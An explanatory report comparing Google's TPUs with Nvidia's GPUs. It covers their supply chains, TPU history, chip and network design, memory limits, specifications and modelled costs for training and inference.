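# Google's TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and the limited supply of AI chips

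## What are GPUs and TPUs, and who stands between a chip design and an AI model?

Graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs) are both accelerators, chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia, an American chip designer, sells its GPUs to any buyer, which makes them merchant chips. AMD and others also make GPUs, but most AI developers buy or rent Nvidia's. Google designs TPUs with partners, and for most of their history it reserved them for its own services and its cloud customers. The TPU began as a custom accelerator, a chip that one large user orders for its own needs.

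The GPU is older than the TPU and was originally built to draw video game graphics. Drawing a scene means doing the same simple calculation for many points at once, and Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) counts neural networks among the "parallel workloads" that suit the same hardware. Nvidia dates its first GPU to 1999. In 2006 it released CUDA, software that lets programmers use a GPU for work other than graphics. AlexNet, a neural network that ran on Nvidia GPUs, won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and in 2017 Nvidia released its first GPU with Tensor Cores, circuits dedicated to matrix arithmetic. A modern data-centre GPU is still a general, programmable chip, but like a TPU it contains specialised matrix hardware.

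### Why AI models need accelerators

Sato and Young (2017), in *An in-depth look at Google’s first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)*, explain the arithmetic with a network of three inputs and two artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, a number that belongs to that neuron and that input, and adds up the results. Suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, the first neuron's weights are 4, 0 and 1, and the second neuron's are 1, 5 and 2. As a matrix multiplication this is

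$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1 & 3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4 & 1\\ 0 & 5\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}11 & 13\end{pmatrix}$$

The 11 is 2×4 + 1×0 + 3×1, and the 13 is 2×1 + 1×5 + 3×2. A simple function, called the activation function, then adjusts each sum before it goes to the next layer of neurons.

None of the six multiplications depends on another, so a chip with six multipliers can do them all at once. Each input is used twice (the 2 is multiplied by both the 4 and the 1), so the chip can fetch it once and reuse it. If the chip handles a batch of requests together, it can reuse the weights as well. An ordinary processor, or CPU, gains little from such parallel work and reuse, because its designers devoted most of the silicon to handling any kind of task in any order. According to Sato and Young, a CPU performs a few operations per tick of its clock, or tens with special instructions,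 while a GPU of the time performed tens of thousands and the first TPU up to 128,000. That TPU had 65,536 multiply-and-add units and a clock that ran at 700 million ticks a second, which comes to 92 trillion operations a second.

Those were operations on small whole numbers. For decimal numbers, engineers usually measure speed in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. Ironwood, the 2025 TPU, peaks at 4,614 trillion FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). No real workload keeps a chip at its peak. Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, is the share of a chip's advertised speed that goes into useful model arithmetic.

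Much of the shortfall comes from waiting for memory. The six networks that Google ran most in 2016 had between 5 million and 100 million weights each, and the chip had to fetch weights from memory before it could multiply by them. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, found that memory speed, not arithmetic, limited four of the six on the first TPU, whose memory delivered 34 gigabytes a second. From the second generation on, Google used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. This raised the speed to 700 gigabytes a second, and Ironwood reaches 7,300.

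Training a model and running it put different demands on this hardware. In training, the developer feeds in data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs improve. This needs as much decimal arithmetic as possible, usually on thousands of accelerators. The accelerators must exchange results at every step, so the links between chips matter nearly as much as the chips. The fastest links form the scale-up network, which lets many accelerators work almost as one machine. One failed chip can also stall the rest. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs each, and Jouppi and colleagues put the useful share of that running time at 93%.

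Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The weights no longer change, and less precise numbers, often 8 bits long, are usually good enough. But a person or program is waiting, so the answer has to come quickly. Google allowed one of its 2016 networks about 7 milliseconds. A chatbot writes its answer a fragment at a time and has to read weights from memory again for each fragment, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed.

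Google now makes separate chips for training and inference. Vahdat's April 2026 announcement, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, describes the TPU 8t, which has more arithmetic capacity and faster links for training, and the TPU 8i, which has more memory bandwidth for inference. Either chip can do the other's work, but less efficiently.

### From design to user

Nvidia designs its GPUs and owns no chip factory. For the TPU, two companies share the designer's place. Google decides what the chip should do and how its parts fit together, and Broadcom, an American chip company, turns that into a design that a factory can make and delivers the product. A securities filing of April 2026 by Broadcom describes an agreement to "develop and supply" future TPUs, along with networking and other components for the racks that hold them. Google is thus a buyer of its own chip: it gets TPUs through Broadcom and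 pays Broadcom a margin, as Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, describe. Broadcom is no longer the only such partner. NAND Research, an analyst firm, reports that Broadcom designed the 8t and MediaTek, a Taiwanese company, the 8i. (It also gives late 2027 for the chips' general release, where Google's own announcement promised 2026.)

The design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The largest foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes both Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Nvidia also names Samsung as a foundry. Accelerators mostly use a leading-edge node, the most advanced manufacturing process in volume use, such as TSMC's 3-nanometre family. Peddie writes in *Google TPUs are becoming a market product* that firms such as Broadcom "design and manufacture" these processors, but "manufacture" is misleading because Broadcom,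 like Nvidia, depends on TSMC's factories.

Nvidia buys its memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. These three companies make practically all HBM, so the eight stacks in each Ironwood package almost certainly come from them too. A packager then joins the processor and memory. The usual method for both GPUs and TPUs is TSMC's CoWoS, which mounts them side by side on a single base layer with very dense wiring. TSMC therefore both makes the processor and packages it with the memory for most accelerators.

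A packaged chip is still only a component. Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test Nvidia's products, many of which Nvidia sells as whole racks. One standard Blackwell rack, a 2024 design, connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs and needs liquid cooling. Google puts four TPUs on a board and 64 in a rack, then cables the racks together into a "pod" of up to 9,216 Ironwood TPUs.

The racks need a building with power and cooling. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run their own data centres and also lease space. Neoclouds are younger companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators. CoreWeave, for example, uses GPUs, and Fluidstack has started using TPUs. Whoever pays for the system has to consider its total cost of ownership (TCO), which includes the chips, financing, power, the building and upkeep over the system's life.

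Several companies usually share the work at this stage. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has arranged to run some TPUs outside Google's cloud. Google designed the chips, but Patel and colleagues list only other companies in the roles that follow. Broadcom sells the finished racks to Anthropic. Fluidstack sets up, cables and tests them, and sends technicians when something breaks. TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, two companies that built their businesses on bitcoin mining, supply the data centres.

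Most developers skip these steps and rent machines from a cloud provider. All the major clouds offer Nvidia's GPUs. Data Center Frontier's *Google's TPU Roadmap* (2025) lists them alongside TPUs on Google's cloud, which makes Google both a customer and a competitor of Nvidia. The AI developer trains a model on the rented or purchased machines, then runs it on the same or other machines for end users, who can't tell which chip it is running on.

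### A short history of the TPU

Google discussed special chips for its data centres as early as 2006 but decided against them. Jouppi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the few programs that would have benefited could run on spare capacity at almost no cost. But in 2013 Google's engineers estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks doing the speech recognition, the company would have to double its data centres.

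Google responded with a crash project to build an inference chip, which aimed to deliver ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. In the meantime, it bought ordinary GPUs for training. The team went from design to working chips in the data centre in 15 months, partly because it kept the TPU simple. The TPU was an add-on card for existing servers, and the server sent it each instruction.

Accounts differ on when the first TPU went into use. Patel and colleagues give 2016, but Google's engineers consistently give 2015, including Jouppi (2017) in *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip*. The best evidence is the first public announcement, of 18 May 2016, in which Jouppi (2016) wrote that TPUs had been running in Google's data centres "for more than a year". They therefore went into use in the first half of 2015 at the latest.

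Google measured the chip as 15 to 30 times as fast at inference as a contemporary Intel CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU. The comparison left out Maxwell, a newer Nvidia generation, because it lacked a form of memory-error protection that Google required in its servers. The figure therefore reflects what Google could have bought in 2015 more than the best GPU of that year. Andy Swing, a Google hardware engineer, recalled in Gartenberg (2024), *TPU transformation*, that the team expected to build fewer than 10,000 of the chips but ended up building more than 100,000 because of demand inside the company.

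By late 2014, while the first chip was still being manufactured, the engineers had concluded that training was now the bottleneck. To address this, they built TPU v2, which Google deployed in 2017. It joined 256 chips into one training machine, using links that Google designed for it. Later generations kept the basic layout and enlarged it. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that the peak speed of a full pod grew about 3,600-fold from TPU v2 to Ironwood, with a factor of 36 coming from the larger number of chips.

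Google began renting TPUs to outsiders through its cloud in early 2018, and for years that was the only way outsiders could use them. In October 2026 Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors that the company now also places TPU systems in customers' own data centres and offers them through other providers, including Oracle. The TPU, a custom accelerator, has thus partly become a merchant chip. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Kurian counted more than 100 "significant" TPU customers.

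### Who owns which layer

The chain from chip design to user has four layers that an AI company might own: the chip design, the cloud that houses the chips, the model, and distribution, meaning the products through which people use the model. Economists call it vertical integration when one firm owns successive stages. In late 2026, the main companies owned the following layers.

| Company | Chips | Cloud | Models | Distribution |
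|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Google Cloud | Gemini | Search, YouTube, Android, Gemini app |
| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | Amazon Web Services | Nova | Online shop, Alexa |
| Microsoft | Maia | Azure | Own models, and OpenAI's | Windows, Office |
| Meta | In-house accelerators | Data centres for its own use | Own models | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| Nvidia | GPU | Supercomputers of its own; sells mainly to other clouds | Nemotron, Cosmos | No mass-market AI product |
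| OpenAI | Own chip in development at the end of 2025 | Mostly rents | GPT | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Uses TPUs, Trainium and GPUs | Mostly rents | Claude | Claude apps, other firms' software |
| CoreWeave | Uses Nvidia's GPUs | Neocloud | None | None |

Amazon and Microsoft, like Google, have something in every column. Ben Kessler, head of a consultancy that resells Google's cloud, told Haranas that "nobody else has" Google's full set, which is wrong if taken literally. But the three companies' entries differ greatly in strength. Google has trained every version of Gemini entirely on TPUs, according to Patel and colleagues, while Microsoft relies heavily on Nvidia's chips and OpenAI's models. Google's distribution is also unusually large. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives a billion users for the Gemini app and $63 billion in quarterly revenue for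 search and related business, about twice the cloud division's revenue.

Nvidia, by contrast, is very strong in one column of the table and depends on selling to nearly every other company in it, including those whose own chips it lists as competition. None of the eight companies owns a foundry or an HBM factory.

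## How do Nvidia's and Google's systems differ in design?

Nvidia and Google both build their accelerators around matrix multiplication. A TPU does this with a few very large grids of multipliers, while an Nvidia GPU divides the work among more than a hundred small programmable processors. Nvidia joins 72 GPUs through switches, while Google wires each TPU to its neighbours in a grid of up to 9,216 chips.

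### Multiplying matrices inside the chip

The core of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of identical cells. At each tick of the clock, a cell multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running total and passes the data on to its neighbours. Suppose that two requests arrive, with inputs (1, 2) and (3, 4), and that the network has two neurons, the first with weights 5 and 7, the second with weights 6 and 8:

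$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5 & 6\\ 7 & 8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19 & 22\\ 43 & 50\end{pmatrix}$$

The TPU loads the four weights into a 2×2 grid, where they stay. The inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right per tick, while the running totals move down. The top row receives the first input of each request (1, then 3). The bottom row receives the second input (2, then 4) one tick later, so that it reaches each cell at the same time as the running total for the same request.

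| Tick | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = 19 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = 43 | 6 + 2×8 = 22 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4×8 = 50 |

The four totals that leave the bottom row are the answers. The chip fetched each input only once, although both neurons needed it, and never sent an intermediate total back to memory. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes this reduction in memory traffic as the purpose of the design.

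Half of the slots in the table are idle only because the example is so small. With 1,000 requests, the same grid would need 1,002 ticks, and every cell would work for 1,000 of them. A bigger grid uses each number it fetches in more calculations but is harder to fill. With Trillium, the generation before Ironwood, Google enlarged its arrays from 128×128 to 256×256 cells. Patel and colleagues credit this change with doubling the chip's peak speed on the same manufacturing process. But a weight matrix 300 columns wide takes two passes through the larger array, and the second uses only 44 of the 256 columns.

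A GPU splits the same job among processors that Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. The GPU in Nvidia's GB300 rack has 160 of them. Each handles its own instructions and has a small fast memory, 128 ordinary arithmetic units and four Tensor Cores. Software divides the answer matrix into tiles and assigns each tile to a processor. The processor copies the rows and columns it needs into its fast memory, its Tensor Cores multiply them block by block, and it writes the finished tile back.

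In the 2×2 example, four processors could each compute one answer. One would fetch 1, 2, 5 and 7 to get 19, another would fetch 1, 2, 6 and 8 to get 22, and so on. Together they would make 16 fetches for eight numbers, whereas the systolic array needed eight. Real tiles are often at least 128 numbers across, which keeps this repetition small.

(The names invite confusion. Google calls the large unit that contains its systolic arrays a "TensorCore", and an Ironwood chip has two. The GPU in a GB300 has 640 of Nvidia's much smaller Tensor Cores.)

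Each processor in a GPU can run different code and read from any address, so even work very different from matrix multiplication runs reasonably well. This flexibility takes up silicon and energy that could otherwise go into multiplication, because the GPU has to handle instructions and copy data between several levels of memory.

A systolic array can only multiply and add in one fixed pattern. It can't sort a list, because sorting requires comparing numbers and moving each one according to its value. The TPU sorts with its much smaller vector units, which apply one operation to a whole row of numbers at once. Language models need some sorting, for example to find the most likely next words.

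Scattered memory access is another weak point for TPUs. A system that recommends videos may look up a few hundred rows in a table of many millions, each at an unpredictable address. Google added a separate unit, the SparseCore, which *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes as specialised for such lookups. Ironwood has four. SparseCores work well for the access patterns Google foresaw, but a new algorithm with a different pattern may have no suitable unit to run on. How much a developer notices these limits depends on the compiler, the software that translates a program for the chip.

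### When memory sets the pace

Neither design helps if the numbers arrive too slowly. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations that a task performs for each byte it fetches from memory. It sets a ceiling on speed, which engineers call the roofline model:

$$\text{speed} \le \min(\text{peak arithmetic speed},\ \text{arithmetic intensity} \times \text{memory bandwidth})$$

Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a memory bandwidth of 7.38 trillion bytes per second, slightly more than Jouppi and colleagues give. At its 8-bit peak of 4,614 trillion operations per second, Ironwood can do 625 operations for each byte moved to or from memory. Memory bandwidth limits its speed on work that needs fewer operations per byte than this, and arithmetic limits it on work that needs more.

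Training is usually above the line, and so is the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the whole prompt. In both cases the chip processes thousands of words together, so it uses each weight thousands of times per fetch.

When a model writes its answer in a single conversation, the chip fetches every 8-bit weight (one byte) for each token (a word or fragment of a word) and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. The intensity is therefore 2 operations per byte. At 7.38 trillion bytes per second, Ironwood can do at most 14.8 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak. Serving many conversations together raises the intensity in proportion, since they share the weights. Ironwood would need a batch of about 313 conversations to reach 625 operations per byte.

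Each conversation still needs its own KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new one. The chip has to read this cache again for each new token, and long documents make the cache larger. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) puts the usual limit for flagship models at a million tokens, roughly 750,000 words.

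Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. If a model uses 8 of 256 experts per token, a batch of 313 tokens gives each expert about 10 on average. The batch would have to grow to about 10,000 tokens for each expert's weights to be reused across an average of 313.

Memory bandwidth also limits how fast a single user gets an answer. If a model has 100 billion 8-bit weights and uses all of them for every token, Ironwood needs 13.6 milliseconds to read them once, so it can generate at most 74 tokens per second in any one conversation. The GPU in Nvidia's newest rack, Vera Rubin, has a memory bandwidth of 19.2 trillion bytes per second and could generate up to 192. Eight Ironwoods could each hold an eighth of the weights and read them in 1.7 milliseconds, but they would have to combine their results after every layer of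 the network, so their speed would depend on the links between them.

### Switched racks and optical grids

Nvidia's scale-up network, NVLink, runs through switches. In a GB200 rack, each of the 72 GPUs has a link to every switch, so data crosses one switch between any two GPUs. Nvidia's product page for the rack lists 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) for each GPU, or 130 TB/s in total. Vera Rubin keeps 72 GPUs and raises the speed to 3 TB/s each.

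Outside the rack, data travels over ordinary data-centre networks, InfiniBand or Ethernet. According to Nvidia's page for Vera Rubin, bandwidth per GPU falls from 3 TB/s inside the rack to 0.45 TB/s outside it. The 72-GPU limit restricts how developers can divide up a model, but they can still train on tens of thousands of GPUs. They put chips that share the arithmetic of one layer in the same rack, because those chips exchange data constantly. Different racks can then train copies of the model on different data and combine their results once per training step.

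Google's network links each chip directly to six neighbours instead of sending every message through a central switch. Google places 64 Ironwood chips in a rack and treats them as a 4×4×4 cube, in which each chip has two neighbours along each of the three axes. Chips at opposite ends of a row also link to each other, which closes the row into a ring. The resulting shape is a three-dimensional torus.

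Links inside the cube use copper, while links that leave through its surface, including those that wrap around to the opposite side, use optical fibre. The number of fibre links a chip needs therefore depends on how many of its sides face outwards.

| Position in the cube | Chips | Optical links per chip | Optical links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Face | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Edge | 24 | 2 | 48 |
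| Corner | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| Whole cube | 64 | 1.5 on average | 96 |

A second way to count gives the same answer: the cube has six sides with 16 chips each, and 6 × 16 = 96.

The fibres run to optical circuit switches, which only redirect light from one fibre into another. An ordinary switch turns the light into an electrical signal, reads the address on each packet of data and turns the signal back into light. Skipping these steps saves power and time, but each connection stays fixed until software changes it. A full pod of 9,216 chips has 144 cubes with 96 fibre connections each, or 13,824 in total. Each switch handles 288 connections, so a pod needs 48 switches.

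The switches let Google build machines of different sizes without moving cables. For a job on 64 chips, they connect the top of a cube to its own bottom. For a job on 128, they connect the top of one cube to the bottom of another, and the top of the second back to the bottom of the first. The two cubes can be anywhere in the data centre. Google calls each such group of chips a slice.

This also lets software work around a broken chip by connecting a healthy cube in place of the chip's own, if one is free. If Google divides a pod into four slices of 2,048 chips (32 cubes) each, 16 of the pod's 144 cubes are left as spares, so up to 16 cubes can fail before any slice has to shrink or stop. A slice of all 9,216 chips has no spares. If each cube worked 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all 144 would work at once only about 87% of the time (0.999 to the power of 144).

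Patel and colleagues conclude that the benefit of larger slices shrinks as they approach about 8,000 chips. In late 2025, Google supported slices of 4 to 2,048 chips, but it uses larger ones itself. It trained Gemini 2.5 on groups of 8,960 chips, the size of a full pod of TPU v5p, an earlier generation.

Comparing 9,216 chips with 72 therefore overstates Google's advantage. The torus suits training, where most traffic can go to neighbouring chips. It suits a mixture of experts less well, because a token may need an expert on any chip, and its data has to pass through the chips in between. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that the longest route in an 8×8×16 torus of 1,024 chips takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps, since the farthest chip on a ring is half the ring away. In Nvidia's rack, data doesn't have to pass through other GPUs, but the rack connects only 72 of them.

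### Separate chips for training and inference

Google's eighth-generation TPUs use different networks for training and inference. The training chip, TPU 8t, keeps the torus and extends it to 9,600 chips. The inference chip, TPU 8i, uses a new layout, Boardfly. Four chips share a board, eight boards form a group in which every board links directly to every other, and optical links join up to 36 groups. This reduces the longest route among 1,024 chips from 16 steps to seven. Google says the layout cuts delay by up to 50% for communication-heavy work. However, a Boardfly pod is smaller, with at most 1,152 chips.

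Google Cloud's *8th generation TPUs* attributes the split between the 8t and the 8i to the diverging needs of training and inference. The 8i, built for inference, has a fifth less peak arithmetic speed than the 8t, but a third more HBM and a third more bandwidth. It also has three times as much SRAM, the small and very fast on-chip memory, so it can keep more of the KV cache there.

The 8t has about 12% less memory bandwidth than Ironwood. Google partly makes up for this with hardware for 4-bit numbers, which take half as many bytes as 8-bit ones. On the 8i, Google replaced the SparseCores with a unit that combines partial results from different parts of the chip, a step needed for every new token. Without SparseCores, the 8i is a poorer choice for recommendation systems with huge lookup tables.

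Nvidia has taken a similar step. It still sells Vera Rubin for both training and inference, but it also offers racks of a separate inference chip, the Groq 3, to work alongside Vera Rubin. According to the bitcoin-mining site Hashrate Index, each Groq chip has about 0.5 gigabytes of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of about 80 TB/s. That is four times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, but holding the 100-billion-weight model from the earlier example would take 200 Groq chips.

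*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more Google systems on 9 November 2026. Both are new configurations of existing chips. They are due in 2027, according to *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition* (Kitson, 2026), which cites Bloomberg.

The TPU 8tx is for governments and regulated businesses with sensitive data. Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt it before use. The 8tx isolates the data and the model's weights in a protected area of the hardware while the model runs. It uses the same silicon as the 8t, but with AMD host processors instead of Google's Axion CPUs and Boardfly instead of the torus. Google expects up to half the delay of the 8t. Radar Digital's *Google launches TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max for artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that this is the manufacturer's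 own figure.

The TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, mainly for models that work with very long texts. Google promises twice the arithmetic speed, SRAM and HBM bandwidth of the 8i. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* calculates that bandwidth would be about 17.2 TB/s, not far below that of a single Rubin GPU. Since arithmetic speed and bandwidth both double, the ratio between them stays the same. The benefit is that twice as much silicon fits in the same rack and more of a model's data stays within one package.

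In November 2026, Google Cloud's product page marked all four eighth-generation systems "Coming soon", while Nvidia listed Vera Rubin as available. For a cloud customer choosing then, the TPU to compare with Rubin was Ironwood.

### Comparing the specifications

The table gives figures per chip, with peak speeds in PFLOP/s, or quadrillions of operations per second. "GB200", "GB300" and "Vera Rubin" each refer to one GPU from the rack of that name.

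| Chip | Peak, 4-bit (PFLOP/s) | Peak, 8-bit (PFLOP/s) | HBM (GB) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | Process node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | No 4-bit hardware | 4.6 | 192 | 7.4 | Not stated |
| GB200 | 10 | 5 | 186 | 8 | 4 nm |
| GB300 | 15 | 5 | 278 | 8 | 4 nm |
| TPU 8t | 12.6 | Not stated | 216 | 6.5 | Apparently 2 nm |
| TPU 8i | 10.1 | Not stated | 288 | 8.6 | Apparently 2 nm |
| Vera Rubin | 35 | 17.5 | 288 | 19.2 | 3 nm |

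The speeds and memory figures come from the makers' own documents. For GB200 and GB300, they are Nvidia's rack totals divided by 72. The process nodes are less certain because the makers' specification tables omit them. Hashrate Index gives 3 nanometres for Rubin. *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, in the hardware list evokernel-specs, gives 4 nanometres for GB300, which is from the same generation as GB200. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that TSMC "apparently" makes at least the processor part of Google's new chips at 2 nanometres.

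Ironwood is close to GB200 in every column that applies to both. Rubin is far ahead of both eighth-generation TPUs in 4-bit arithmetic and has more than twice their memory bandwidth. But Nvidia has already lowered some of Rubin's figures. Tom's Hardware reported a bandwidth of 22 TB/s per GPU when Nvidia launched the system in January 2026, but by late October Nvidia's own page listed 19.2. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published *TPUv7*, had earlier reported that memory makers were struggling to reach the speed Nvidia wanted and that the first shipments would probably be closer to 20. That may be why the figure fell, but Nvidia has not confirmed it. The NVLink figure also fell, from 3.6 to 3 TB/s per GPU.

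Peak speeds are harder to compare, partly because companies count operations in different ways. Nvidia advertises 50 PFLOP/s for Rubin in inference but labels this a "sparse" figure, which applies when many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. The "dense" figure, which counts only the multiplications the chip performs, is 35 PFLOP/s. The table uses dense figures throughout, so its 8-bit speeds for GB200 and GB300 are half of what Nvidia advertises. Tom's Hardware compares the 8i Max's speed of about 20 PFLOP/s with Rubin's 50, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

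Google's comparisons can mislead too. Vahdat wrote in April that an 8t pod has nearly three times the computing performance of the previous generation. Dividing the 8t pod's 4-bit peak (9,600 chips × 12.6 PFLOP/s) by the Ironwood pod's 8-bit peak (9,216 chips × 4.6 PFLOP/s) gives about that ratio. Gupta and Mugazambi write that 4-bit numbers double the speed of the 8t's multiplier, which implies about 6.3 PFLOP/s per chip at 8 bits. A developer who stays with 8-bit numbers would then get about 1.4 times the previous performance per pod.

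Clock speed is a subtler problem. A chip's theoretical peak is the number of operations each unit performs per tick, times the number of units, times the number of ticks per second. But under heavy load a chip draws more power and gets hotter, and GPUs automatically slow their clocks to stay within their limits. Patel and colleagues write that Nvidia and AMD calculate the peak from the highest clock speed the chip can reach, even if only briefly. Real models achieve a smaller share of the peak than large matrix multiplications chosen to run as fast as possible. In tests with such multiplications, Nvidia's Hopper generation reached about 80% of its advertised peak, Blackwell somewhere in the 70s and AMD's MI300 series between 50% and 70%.

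Some tests hide this effect by multiplying matrices that contain only zeros. A transistor uses most of its energy when it switches between 0 and 1. With all zeros, few transistors switch, so the chip stays within its power limit and its clock keeps running fast. The chip performs the advertised number of operations per second, but it could not sustain that speed with the varied numbers of a real model.

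Patel and colleagues consider the TPU's advertised figures more realistic than Nvidia's. They argue that Google built the chip mainly for itself and had little reason to exaggerate, and that it prefers to run its hardware below the limit so that fewer chips fail. That is plausible for the older generations, but Google now sells TPUs to outsiders and has the same incentive to exaggerate as Nvidia.

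Which chip is faster can depend on how much of its peak speed each one sustains. GB200 has a peak of 5 PFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, compared with 4.6 for Ironwood. If GB200 sustains 75% of its peak, it delivers 3.75 PFLOP/s, and Ironwood would be faster if it sustained more than about 81% of its own.

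## Which system does the same work for less money?

For 8-bit work, Google's Ironwood TPU is cheaper than Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in both the best-known public cost model and the first third-party test of Ironwood. Both come from SemiAnalysis and assume prices that only very large customers can get. Nvidia does better when a developer can use 4-bit numbers, and usually when a TPU customer pays list price. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs may have closed much of the remaining cost gap, but nobody has published a direct test of them against a TPU.

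### The cost of useful arithmetic

A cheap chip is expensive to use if it spends most of its time waiting. A fair comparison therefore divides the hourly cost by the speed the chip delivers in practice, which is its peak speed times its MFU:

$$\text{cost of useful arithmetic}=\frac{\text{hourly cost}}{\text{peak speed}\times\text{MFU}}$$

Patel and colleagues made this comparison for training in November 2025. They estimated that Anthropic would pay Google $1.60 an hour for each of the 600,000 Ironwoods it had agreed to rent, and that it could reach 40% MFU on them. They put this price about 41% below the cost of a GB300, which implies that a GB300 costs $2.71 an hour (1.60 ÷ 0.59). They assumed 30% MFU for the GB300, which is their rule of thumb for training on Nvidia's GPUs.

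Briefly's *TPU v7, Google's answer to Nvidia's Blackwell is nearly here* confirms the makers' dense 8-bit peaks of about 4.6 PFLOP/s for Ironwood and 5 for GB300. In dollars per useful PFLOP/s over one hour, the costs are

$$\text{Ironwood: }\frac{1.60}{4.614\times 0.40}=0.87\qquad\text{GB300: }\frac{2.71}{5\times 0.30}=1.81$$

One PFLOP/s sustained for an hour is 3.6 quintillion operations. Anthropic would pay $0.87 for that much arithmetic on Ironwood and $1.81 on GB300. Ironwood therefore costs 52% less, the same saving that Patel and colleagues calculate.

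Ironwood could waste much more of its speed before it lost this advantage. The two costs are equal when its MFU is 1.60 ÷ (4.614 × 1.81), or about 19%. Between 40% and 19%, the saving shrinks slowly at first and then quickly:

| Ironwood's MFU | Cost per useful PFLOP/s-hour | Compared with GB300 at 30% MFU |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.87 | 52% cheaper |
| 35% | $0.99 | 45% cheaper |
| 30% | $1.16 | 36% cheaper |
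| 25% | $1.39 | 23% cheaper |
| 20% | $1.73 | 4% cheaper |
| 15% | $2.31 | 28% more expensive |

At equal MFU, the saving is 36%. The rest depends on Anthropic using a TPU more efficiently than developers typically use a GPU. Patel and colleagues expect this because Anthropic employs former Google compiler experts who can write their own low-level code for TPUs, and because Nvidia's advertised peak is harder to sustain. The second reason is sound, but the first compares an unusually skilled TPU customer with an average GPU customer. Anthropic's engineers would probably exceed 30% MFU on a GB300 too. If they reached 40% on the GB300 and only 30% on Ironwood, the saving would be 15%.

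Comparing Ironwood with GB300 also makes Ironwood look better. GB300 costs more than GB200 but has the same 8-bit peak. The extra money pays for more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic, which don't affect this calculation. Patel and colleagues put Anthropic's price about 30% below the cost of a GB200, which implies that a GB200 costs $2.29 an hour. Against GB200, the 52% saving falls to 43%.

GB300 can instead be the cheaper system in 4-bit arithmetic. It peaks at 15 PFLOP/s, and Ironwood has no 4-bit hardware. A GB300 that sustained 21% of its 4-bit peak would match Ironwood's $0.87, and at 30% it would cost $0.60. 4-bit performance matters more for inference than for training.

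For the part of inference when the model writes its answer, memory bandwidth is usually a better basis for comparing chips than arithmetic speed. Ironwood costs about $0.22 an hour for each TB/s of bandwidth (1.60 ÷ 7.38) and GB300 about $0.34 (2.71 ÷ 8), so Ironwood is again 36% cheaper at full use.

All these costs are modelled. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce, but the inputs are hard to check because SemiAnalysis estimated both Anthropic's price and MFU, and only paying subscribers can see the detailed cost breakdown. SemiAnalysis sells its research to investors and other institutions, and its article advertises those products.

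### Why Google pays less per chip

Google pays less than Anthropic for the same chip. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that an Ironwood, including its share of the network, costs Google about 44% less to own than a GB200 would, or about $1.28 an hour against $2.29 on their 2025 figures. The firm's 2026 estimates are lower for both chips, but the difference is still 44%. *Internal vs external TCO* gives $1.03 an hour for Google's Ironwoods, and *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) gives $1.84 for a GB200.

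Patel and colleagues attribute the gap to supplier margins. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a product that costs $25 to make sells for $100. Nvidia earns a margin on the whole system, including the CPUs, switches, network cards, memory and cables. Google also pays Broadcom a high margin, but it is considerably lower than Nvidia's and applies mainly to the TPU silicon. XPU.pub writes that Ironwood needs about as much power as Blackwell, so power does not explain the difference.

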